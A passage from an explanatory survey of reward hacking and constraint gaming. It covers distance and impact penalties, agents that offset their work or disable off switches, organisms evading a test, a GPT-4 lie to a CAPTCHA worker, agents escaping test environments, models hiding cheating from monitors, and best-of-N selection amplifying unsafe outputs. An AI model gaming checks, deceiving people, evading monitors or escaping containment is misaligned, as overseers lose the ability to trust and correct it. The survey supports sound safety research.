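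The table gives true reward on their five tasks, where higher is better. For the language model, each response counts as a single step, so the two penalties differ only in whether they use χ² or KL.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy reward, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
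| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking on every task. It recovered about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward on traffic and glucose, but only about 11% on the pandemic task. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by true reward, which designers can't see in practice. This matters less because the method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) still recommended it over the usual KL penalty.

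### When closeness blocks improvement

A penalty on distance from a reference policy discourages good changes along with bad ones if the best policy behaves very differently from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) make this objection and test it in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*.

Suppose a safe reference policy earns a measured reward of 10, the best honest policy earns 15 at a distance of 5 from the reference, and a hacking policy earns 40 at a distance of 15. With a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the honest policy beats the reference only if λ is below 1 and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 2.5, so training never selects it. As λ rises, training switches from the hacking policy straight to the reference.

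Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski looked for a suitable λ in four small grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. They tried two distance measures and two ways of turning the learned values into policies. In one grid world, a suitable λ existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the combination. In two others it existed in at most 60% and 30% of runs, and in the last it never existed. The test checked only whether the objective could rank three given policies correctly, and was not a full training comparison. Its reference policy had been trained in a simplified world. Laidlaw and colleagues had good results on another version of the tomato-watering task with a different base policy, so much probably depends on the reference. Their method also guarantees only that the system won't do worse than the base policy, so it may still miss the best one.

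The alternative that Opryshko and colleagues propose filters what the system learns from, and needs no safe reference policy. It works as follows:

1. Before the main training, the system learns to predict rewards from data that contain no hacking.
2. When a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the system makes two temporary copies of itself. One copy trains with the new experience and the other without it.
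3. The system scores the behaviour of both copies with its current estimate of reward, which stays fixed during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives it 5 points for a step that moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from this experience goes back to the tile and pushes the box up less. The copy therefore scores worse under the old estimate, so the system discards the experience. Across the four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary learners hacked the reward.

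The main drawback is the extra computation and data the method needs. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks, and the early data for the grid worlds had to come from a special version without the flaw. In the tomato task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the method worked only when the system had a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. The method also fails if the initial estimate already assigns a high value to the exploit. The delivery robot might well have this problem, because a quick trip through the school lane with no recorded near misses would look like an ordinary good trip.

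### Penalizing impact

An impact penalty discourages large changes of any kind to the world. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase even if nobody told it to protect vases. But some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead of banning such changes. The agent will still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't break the vase to save a few seconds.

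Relative reachability penalizes an agent for the fraction of states it can no longer reach, compared with a baseline. Suppose a room has two vases and four places where the agent can stand, which makes 16 states, all reachable at first. After the agent breaks one vase it can reach only 8, so the penalty is 8/16 = 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only 4, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for the first vase, so breaking the second adds no penalty.

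Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures an agent's impact in terms of goals rather than states. It gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. The extra reward functions can be random, because an action like breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals at once. In one grid world, five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of.

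AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on increases what it can do. This happened when Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties that counted only losses. But they note that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable changes.

The strength of the penalty, λ, determines how much performance the designers give up. In experiments by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the extra rewards. The reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never went there. The researchers suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

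### Offsetting

The penalty needs a baseline, and a poor choice creates a new form of constraint gaming. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another grid world, a vase moves along a belt and breaks at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as impact at every later step. To avoid the penalty for this impact, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt to break. On a scale from 0 for unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible, agents with several of the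 penalties that use this baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

The repair, called the stepwise inaction baseline, compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The comparison also includes what would happen later if the agent did nothing afterward, which catches delayed harm, such as a vase that will break two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. With this baseline, none of the penalties in the vase test led the agent to offset.

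Krakovna and colleagues tested the repair in small grid worlds, and say that the exact form of relative reachability takes too much computation in more complex environments. The repair can also miss damage when doing nothing would be worse. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as added impact. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

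### Acting through a second agent

Armstrong found a more serious problem in a series of posts in February 2020. Suppose an agent builds a helper robot and then stands still. The stepwise baseline compares the agent's action at each step with doing nothing. Since the agent is already doing nothing, its penalty is zero at every step, even while the helper smashes vases. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a second agent "completely undermines all impact measures" that use this baseline.

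Looking ahead helps to some extent, because the agent is then penalized for building the helper if the helper's later actions change what the agent could achieve. But the penalty still tracks only the first agent's abilities. In Armstrong's example, one extra reward is for standing on a red button. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* values each position by how soon the agent could get to the button, so the penalty discourages the agent from learning to teleport. The helper can learn to teleport without that penalty. *Appendix* adds that a powerful helper has many ways to control the agent's expected rewards and so keep the penalty very low. For instance, the helper could hold the agent back so that the agent's measured abilities don't change.

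One commenter suggested an extra reward for reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed, so that building the helper would always carry a penalty. In *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong replied that this requires defining a second agent in general, a problem he feels is unsolvable. He added that the penalty for building the helper must also outweigh the penalties the agent would have incurred without one.

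Penalties that count only lost abilities are less exposed to this trick, which mainly hides gains in power, but they are the ones that led agents to disable the off switch. MIRI points out that a quantilizer has some protection too, since it will seldom hand a decision to a maximizer if its trusted distribution makes doing so bizarre. That protection is weaker if the trusted people routinely delegate work to AI agents.

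### Who defends these proposals now

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) supports a modified form of impact penalty. It replaces AUP's reward functions with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers no longer have to guess λ in advance, but someone or something still has to recognize an undesirable outcome when it happens.

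Quantilizers now have fewer direct advocates. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that a natural way to build one is to sample from a generative model, such as a language model, on the condition that the output scores well. But the post suggests that quantilizing adds little to what such a model already offers. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, proponents of risk-averse AI called quantilizers a cool idea, similar in spirit to their own proposal but different in some important ways.

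## Do trained systems find gaps in their constraints?

The four views rest on different guesses about how often a system will find a gap that its designers missed. The delivery robot was almost certain to find the school lane, but real systems search far larger spaces.

Most documented cases involve a faulty reward rather than a faulty limit, so each one needs to be labeled as constraint gaming, constraint violation or ordinary reward hacking.

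### Warships as fuel tenders

Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived in 1976. It searched for new concepts by applying rules of thumb, and it could invent new rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen anyone play it. Eurisko's fleet won, and a new fleet won in 1982.

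One rule required every fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb was to take any relation between two things and ask what happens when both are the same thing. For addition, this gives doubling. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) explains that, for the fleet, this rule of thumb suggested using warships as the tenders. Whenever a front-line ship took moderate damage, it traded places with a tender, so the reserved tonnage became a supply of fresh warships. The rules explicitly permitted the swap, but players had used it only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate, when they had little left besides tenders.

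This is constraint gaming because the fleet held back the required tonnage and broke no rule, yet the requirement no longer kept those ships out of the fight. The only harm was to the game. The tournament directors disliked how powerful the tactic was, and from 1982 ships could no longer trade places instantly.

Other designs worked the same way. A hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. In another design, each fighter carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier, then jettisoned the excess. The publishers changed the rules to ban this design too.

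According to Lenat, the new rules "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet. The winning strategies were not near neighbours, though the pattern otherwise resembles Yudkowsky's loop. Most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, and most of the 1982 ships were fast and had no armour. Eurisko kept its general lessons about the game, such as that nearly extreme designs tend to win, and applied them to the new rules.

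The program's share of this work is uncertain. In *EURISKO*, Lenat credits himself with about 60% and the program with 40%. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, deleted the rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He says that the program came up with all the innovative designs, but that he had to recognize the value of some of them. Sceptics suspect that even 40% is too high, and that the program mostly saved Lenat from playing out battles by hand. The case is therefore better evidence of what a person and a search program can find together than of what a program can find alone.

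Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so Eurisko served his intentions but defeated those of the people who wrote the rules. The rule writers had run their own computer optimization, which convinced them that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. Their method used the same rules as Eurisko but missed the gaps it found. Lenat attributes Eurisko's advantage partly to its lack of common sense, since human players tended to design fleets that would make sense in a real war.

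### Organisms that copied slowly only during the test

In digital evolution, programs copy themselves with random changes, and the ones that copy fastest take over the population. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes, describes a researcher named Ofria who wanted to stop his organisms from copying faster over time. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

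Copying rates stayed level at first, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They passed the test with a rate of zero and copied faster everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

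A filter that catches half of the offending mutants is weak against a population that keeps producing them. If ten arise independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, and it can then spread. In his final repair, Ofria dropped the separate test, tracked each organism's copying rate in the normal environment, and eliminated any that copied faster than its ancestors. This worked because the system now measured copying rate in the environment where he wanted to limit it.

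Both evasions were constraint gaming, because the test results stayed within the limit while the copying rate did not. Selection kept whichever variants the test failed to remove, so no organism needed to intend the evasion.

### When repairs hold

Several more cases come from the same collection and from *AI Finds A Way*, which has 26 anecdotes from machine learning. The older collection includes GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by digital evolution, and *AI Finds A Way* includes the games and the robot claw.

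| System | Limit or target | What it did | What remained | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, on a sorting program | The output must be in order | Returned an empty list | Nothing sorted | Reward hacking |
| GenProg, on other code | A cap on processor use | Produced programs that slept forever | Programs that never finished | Constraint gaming |
| Robot claw | A person must judge from video that the claw holds an object | Put the claw between the camera and the object | No grasp | Reward hacking |
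| StarCraft II armies | Win the battle | Left the zone where the learner controlled them, so the game's built-in AI fought for them | No learned tactics | Reward hacking |
| Hide-and-seek teams | Walls around the play area and a penalty for agents outside it | Pushed the ramps that seekers climb out through the walls | Seekers without ramps | Constraint gaming |

The walls around the hide-and-seek play area were added to fix an earlier problem. The area originally had no edge, and the hiders won by running away forever behind a wall they carried. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized agents according to how far outside it they went. The penalty applied to agents, not objects, and the hiders later pushed objects through the boundary to their advantage.

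Something similar happened when physicists wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Other fixes worked. Changing GenProg's scoring or banning certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs in every case the collection reports. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved the problem with the claw. *AI Finds A Way* gives conflicting accounts of the StarCraft case. According to one passage, the armies left the control zone after researchers had patched an earlier exploit, but according to another, this happened in the first experiments. The case therefore shouldn't count as a patch that led to a new exploit.

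A system can also find a gap and then stop using it. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft and rewarded them for getting certain items. A glitch in the game's recipe book can put an item in the inventory that the player hasn't crafted. One agent learned to collect its reward with this glitch and made no further progress, because the fake items don't work as tools. Another agent, which had learned from recordings of the first few minutes of human play, didn't get stuck this way. Once an agent can use real tools to earn later rewards, the glitch loses it more reward than it gains. This fits the condition from the delivery example, that a gap causes trouble when using it earns more reward than the best honest behaviour.

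People collected these anecdotes because they were surprising, and nobody recorded how many systems found no gap. The anecdotes show that very simple searches can game a limit, but not how often this happens.

### Every unit of dirt accounted for

Osei's cleaning robot is more informative about repairing such gaps, because Osei built the gap deliberately and could measure all of it. The unconstrained robot did ordinary reward hacking: it hid dirt under a rug and actually cleaned none of the four dirty cells, while the constrained robot cleaned two.

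The table shows how much each unit of dirt adds to the three episode totals, including the cost Osei assigned for covering dirt or still holding it at the last step.

| What the robot does with the unit | Sensor total | Truly cleaned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up and delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks it up and still holds it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

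In every row, the sensor's number is the sum of the other two. Each unit ends the episode in exactly one row, because the robot can carry only one unit, can put it down only in the bin, and has no way to remove a rug. Adding up the rows for all the units gives:

sensor total = truly cleaned + cost

The identity holds for any policy, so if the designer ends each episode once the cost reaches K, the amount actually cleaned in every episode is at least the sensor total minus K. But a robot that does nothing also satisfies this, since its sensor total and the amount it cleans are both zero.

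Osei checked the identity (sensor total = dirt cleaned + cost) on the trained robots. The unconstrained robot had a sensor total of 2, with 0 cleaned and a cost of 2. The constrained robot had a total of 3, with 2 cleaned and a cost of 1. That cost was the dirt left in its grip, although Osei's discussion says that the final policy abandoned none. The unconstrained robot's figures also disagree slightly. Its sensor reading rose from 20 to 23, which implies that three cells had changed, not two. If the third unit was in its grip, the true total was 3, with 0 cleaned and a cost of 3, and the identity still holds.

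The leftover unit may be partly due to timing. Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of a multiplier that adjusts, and the learner discounts later rewards by 5% per step. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately. If the penalty for holding it arrives 14 steps later, it is worth only 2 × 0.95^14 = 0.98 at pickup, so picking up dirt and never delivering it still yields a tiny net gain. Delivering earns more, so the best policy doesn't change, but the penalty only weakly discourages holding the dirt. The learner's inputs also don't include the number of steps left. Osei attributes the uncleaned dirt to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid, which could well be the larger cause.

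The improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty either. The constrained robot trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500, and half of each batch of the constrained robot's training data came from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance drifted back towards that of the unconstrained one. The penalty discourages covering dirt, but the demonstrations probably explain much of the delivering, which random exploration rarely discovers.

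Suppose Osei had noticed the rug trick but not that the robot could hold on to dirt, so that only covering carried a cost. No one has run this experiment, but the result can be worked out from the table. The robot gets the sensor reward for a unit when it picks the unit up, and gets nothing more for delivering it. But it must empty its hands before it can pick up the next unit, so it delivers three units, picks up the fourth, and has no reason to take that one to the bin. The sensor total is 4, the cost is 0, and the robot has actually cleaned 3 cells, or 4 if it happens to deliver the last unit.

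That is constraint gaming, but the robot's carrying capacity keeps it small. If the robot had a bag that held four units, it could pick up all the dirt and never visit the bin. Under the same cost function, the sensor total would again be 4 and the cost 0, but the robot would have cleaned nothing. A designer who tested the penalty on the one-unit robot would see a loss of at most one unit and might reasonably think the remaining gap was minor.

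The full cost signal avoids this because it exactly equals the difference between the sensor total and the true reward. Anyone who can write such a signal can subtract it from the sensor total to get the true reward, and so hardly needs the constraint. The experiment therefore supports the view that designers can repair a gap they fully understand, but it doesn't test whether a learner would find one they had overlooked.

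### Why standard benchmarks report no gaming

The large body of work on safe reinforcement learning does not settle the question. Researchers have trained many constrained agents on public benchmarks such as *Safety Gym* and reported their rewards, costs and violations. But in these benchmarks the simulator's cost function defines what counts as harm, and researchers use that same function both to train the agent and to judge whether it was safe.

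Under that arrangement, counted harm and actual harm are the same by definition, so a policy that meets its budget is safe and one that exceeds it has committed a violation. Gaming would require the two to differ. Such a benchmark can still reveal things that the average hides, such as a few very high-cost episodes, but it can't reveal harm that the cost function doesn't record. For example, the delivery robot would get a perfect safety score if the town evaluated it with the cameras in the market square.

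To detect gaming, an evaluation needs a measure of harm that training doesn't use. Existing benchmarks would be fairly easy to adapt. In a navigation task with eight hazards, for example, the learner's cost function could count contact with six of them, and the final evaluation could count all eight. Contact with the two uncounted hazards wouldn't by itself show gaming, since a robot trained without any constraint would also run into them. But if the constrained robot touches them more often than the unconstrained one, the limit has shifted harm to hazards it doesn't count, as the cameras moved near misses from the square to the lane.

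Some tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from 2017, have this kind of split in the reward. The agent gets an observed reward, while the researchers keep a hidden performance score that can disagree with it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns these environments into text to test language models on them.

### Language models on hidden scores

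Çağatan and Zhao tested four models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family in 100 episodes of each environment. Stronger models were available by the time of the paper. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the possible actions, but did not describe the goal or the rewards. The table gives average scores for two of the models, and higher is better.

| Environment | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
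|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato watering | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe interruptibility | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

The absent supervisor task comes closest to constraint gaming. The observed reward includes a fine for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score counts the shortcut every time. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas a system exploiting the gap would take it only when the supervisor was away. Both models did far better on the observed score because it leaves out the fine when no supervisor is present, not because they adjusted their behavior.

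High hidden scores need to be interpreted with the same care. The Qwen model scored very well on safe interruptibility, which measures whether an agent lets itself be shut down. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the object up.

In the boat race, the intended behaviour is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini instead moved back and forth between two cells, collecting reward from a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a poor strategy, because it earned an observed score of only 9.43, while the Qwen model earned 24.07 by completing laps. Missing instructions probably explain some of the failures as well. When the researchers told the Instruct version of the Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, a little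 over half of the distance to the Thinking version's 48.42. They stress that the Instruct version still fell short of a model that had received no instructions, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

Smaller Qwen models trained directly on the observed reward scored higher on it, but their hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse. The paper attributes this to the models being competent enough to find a rewarding behaviour early and settle on it before trying the safe alternative. Prompts that encouraged exploration and a training term that rewards varied behaviour did not solve the problem. These are cases of ordinary reward hacking, but the mechanism applies to constraints too. A learner that settles on the first rewarding behaviour that passes its limit may never discover the best safe one.

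### Gaps that models were slow to use

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* points to the opposite conclusion. The group, known for its open language models, tried to produce reward hacking deliberately. It built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers, along with one secure checker for comparison. Each problem's description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

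Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the checker's flaws very slowly, if at all, although the researchers tried many versions of the training. The gap between the flawed checker's score and the secure checker's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap didn't come from cheating, because a checker with too few tests also passes honest answers that contain bugs. High rates of hacking appeared only when the prompt told the models to look for hacks, a setup EleutherAI considered too unlike ordinary training to be useful.

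The researchers then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find the gaps, but GPT-OSS used them more readily. A test that asks a model to find exploits therefore doesn't measure how readily it would use them unprompted.

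Other researchers gave a smaller Qwen 3 model programming problems whose checker had the same single flaw throughout, and the model learned to exploit it in every run. The contrast with EleutherAI's result suggests that the type of gap matters as well as the model. Once a learner stumbles on a flaw present in every problem, it may be rewarded for exploiting it thousands of times. With 26 kinds of flaw, each discovery applies to fewer problems, so training reinforces it less.

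The same researchers compared two ways of using a cheating detector during training. They either penalized the flagged answers or screened them out so that the model gained nothing from them. With a perfect detector, both methods nearly eliminated the cheating. With less accurate detectors, penalties suppressed it better but harmed the model's programming ability more, because they also applied to honest answers flagged by mistake. Results varied a great deal from run to run, so the ranking of the two methods is less certain than the finding that either can work.

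When a detector misses some cheating, the penalty must be large enough that cheating earns less on average than an honest wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer earns a reward of 0.5 for being in the right format, and an answer that fools the checker earns 3.5. If the detector catches 90% of the cheating and the penalty is 3, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, so a model that can't solve the problem learns to cheat. The penalty has to exceed 3 / 0.9 = 3.33 to prevent this. An adjustable multiplier could reach that level by itself, because it rises with every cheat the detector catches.

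Raising the penalty for detected cheating makes up for missed cases only if the detector's misses are random. If it always misses the same kind of cheating, that kind is never penalised, and training favours it over the kinds the detector catches. A higher penalty then strengthens this shift. Researchers have also found that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide the cheating from it instead of giving it up.

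Changing the information a detector receives can work better than increasing the penalty. *AI Finds A Way* describes a system meant to collect programming puzzles for every combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled them by the skills they required. The first model began adding comments to simple puzzles that falsely described them as needing advanced skills, and the second model labelled them accordingly. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments. This was reward hacking rather than constraint gaming, but the same fix applies to any learned filter that reads text written by the system it is checking.

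### Outside the test environment

In a well-known real-world case of gaming a limit, OpenAI's GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA during a safety evaluation by having a paid human worker solve it. Websites use these picture puzzles to keep programs out, but they can check only whether someone has solved the puzzle. Paying people to hand out heroin in Yudkowsky's story is the same strategy. But the researchers had supplied the account on the hiring website, suggested hiring a worker and carried out the model's instructions by hand. GPT-4 itself contributed a lie, telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. The case shows that the model could take part in such a strategy and lie to support it, but not that it would have found the strategy without help.

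In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. This was a violation when the agents broke through a barrier, but closer to gaming when a faulty setup had left access open.

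## Does stronger optimization magnify a small error in the constraint?

Wachi and colleagues show that nearly 100% of a system's final outputs can be unsafe even when only 1% of the responses it generates are unsafe and still pass its safety check. In the procedure they study, a safety model screens N responses from a language model, and a reward model picks the best of those that pass. A larger N gives the reward model more responses to choose from, so N measures how hard the system optimizes.

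### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues separate two causes of unsafe output. Contamination is the presence of unsafe responses among those that pass the safety model, and amplification is the extra weight that the ranking gives them. For the delivery robot, the unwatched school lane is the contamination, and its higher return (9, against 7 for the canal path) produces the amplification. Raising N can greatly increase the amplification but doesn't change the contamination, because each new response has the same chance of being unsafe and passing.

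Choose any score t. Let a(t) be the probability that a single response is safe, passes and scores above t. Let u(t) be the same probability for an unsafe response that passes. Then:

probability of returning an unsafe response ≥ (1 − a(t))^N − (1 − a(t) − u(t))^N

The first term is the probability that none of the N responses is a safe one scoring above t. The second is the probability that no passing response of either kind scores above t. Subtracting leaves the cases where at least one unsafe response beats t and no safe one does, and in those cases the system must return an unsafe response. The upper bound comes from the opposite situation. If some safe response scores above a level s and no unsafe one does, the system can't return an unsafe response, so:

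probability of returning an unsafe response ≤ 1 − [(1 − u(s))^N − (1 − a(s) − u(s))^N]

Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the safety model and outscore every safe response. Let t be the highest score that a safe passing response can get. Then a(t) = 0 and u(t) = 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N. The bound rises from about 10% at N = 10 to 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500, even though the safety model makes the same errors at the same rate.

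The unsafe responses don't all have to beat every safe one. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe choice tends to 1 as N grows if there is a rising sequence of score levels t_N for which:

N × a(t_N) → 0 and N × u(t_N) → ∞

The expected number of safe responses above the level is N × a(t_N), and the expected number of unsafe ones is N × u(t_N), so the condition concerns only the very highest scores. Unsafe responses can score worse on average and still get the top score, provided that they dominate among the highest scores. For example, the condition holds however rare unsafe responses are if the true rewards lie within a limited range and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a wider spread on unsafe responses than on safe ones.

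High average accuracy gives little protection. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses, where the unsafe one has probability ε and the typical error of both models shrinks in proportion to √ε. A system that draws ln(1/δ) / ε responses returns the unsafe one with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.0001, the safety model's typical error is at most 0.01, yet about 30,000 responses are enough for a 95% chance of failure. If the unsafe response is ten times rarer, the system needs ten times as many responses to fail as often.

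### A small simulation

The researchers first tested this in a simulation with three kinds of response.

| Kind | Share of responses | Passes the filter | True reward | Spread of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With N = 1, 2.3% of the responses returned were unsafe, close to the 1 in 40 we would expect from the shares. With N = 8,192, the unsafe share rose to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. A batch of that size contains about 3,200 safe responses and 82 unsafe ones. The top score is typically about 1.5 among the safe responses and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones. The top unsafe score is higher because the reward model makes much larger errors on unsafe responses.

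Picking a passing response at random kept the unsafe share near its starting level at every N, so drawing more responses was not the cause on its own. When Wachi and colleagues gave unsafe responses the same error spread as safe ones, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32, so stronger optimization made the system safer in that version. With an intermediate spread of 0.6, 70% of choices were unsafe at N = 8,192.

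### The same test on language models

Wachi and colleagues then took 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, answer each 256 times. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. There were too many answers to check by hand, so they used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to determine which were actually unsafe.

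The system can return an unsafe answer either because every answer that passed the filter was unsafe, or because some were safe but an unsafe one scored higher. The table shows the two cases separately, in percent, and includes a run with a second reward model, Skywork, and a run with a second filter, ShieldGemma. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe answer available, N = 256 | Unsafe answer outscored a safe one, N = 256 |
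|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

With Beaver, sampling more answers made the output less safe, even though the samples were more likely to include a safe answer. As the number of samples N grew, Beaver's own scores rose, while GPT-5-mini's ratings of whether answers were both safe and useful fell.

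With Skywork, more sampling made the output safer. The answers, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the ranking. Beaver tended to give its highest scores to unsafe answers, while Skywork tended to give them to safe ones. We therefore can't tell from a filter's error rate whether stronger optimization will increase or reduce the harm. A good ranking can even make up for some of the filter's mistakes.

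Beaver is the Safe RLHF project's reward model, which learns only from comparisons of helpfulness. That training does little to lower its score for a helpful answer to a harmful request, which may explain why its ranking favoured the unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues don't test this explanation. They point out that Skywork's good result covers only the sample sizes they tried. A few unsafe answers with extremely high scores could still dominate the selection at a larger N.

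A larger reward model doesn't necessarily rank answers more accurately. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit reward models. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones. Every model was weak against at least one kind of exploit. On one kind, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time.

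### What staying close can and cannot fix

Developers can also limit how far the ranking moves the system away from ordinary passing responses. Let κ be the unsafe share among passing responses before any ranking, and let χ² measure how far the final choice departs from that distribution, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for any procedure that returns only passing responses:

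unsafe share ≤ κ + √(χ² × κ × (1 − κ))

N doesn't appear in the formula. If κ is 1%, a procedure with χ² = 1 returns an unsafe response at most 11% of the time, and one with χ² = 4 at most 21%. A procedure that always chooses from the unsafe 1% has χ² = 99, and the bound rises to 100%. When χ² = 0, there is no ranking and the unsafe share is exactly κ.

Like the quantilizer bound, this one holds however many options the system considers. But staying close to the passing responses also means staying close to the unsafe ones among them, so the bound can't guarantee an unsafe share lower than the share the filter let through. Reducing that share, κ, requires a better filter. Wachi and colleagues show that κ is at most e² / (b² × q), where e is the filter's typical error, b its passing threshold and q the share of responses that pass. With e = 0.1, b = 0.95 and q = 0.8, at most 1.4% of the passing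 responses are unsafe.

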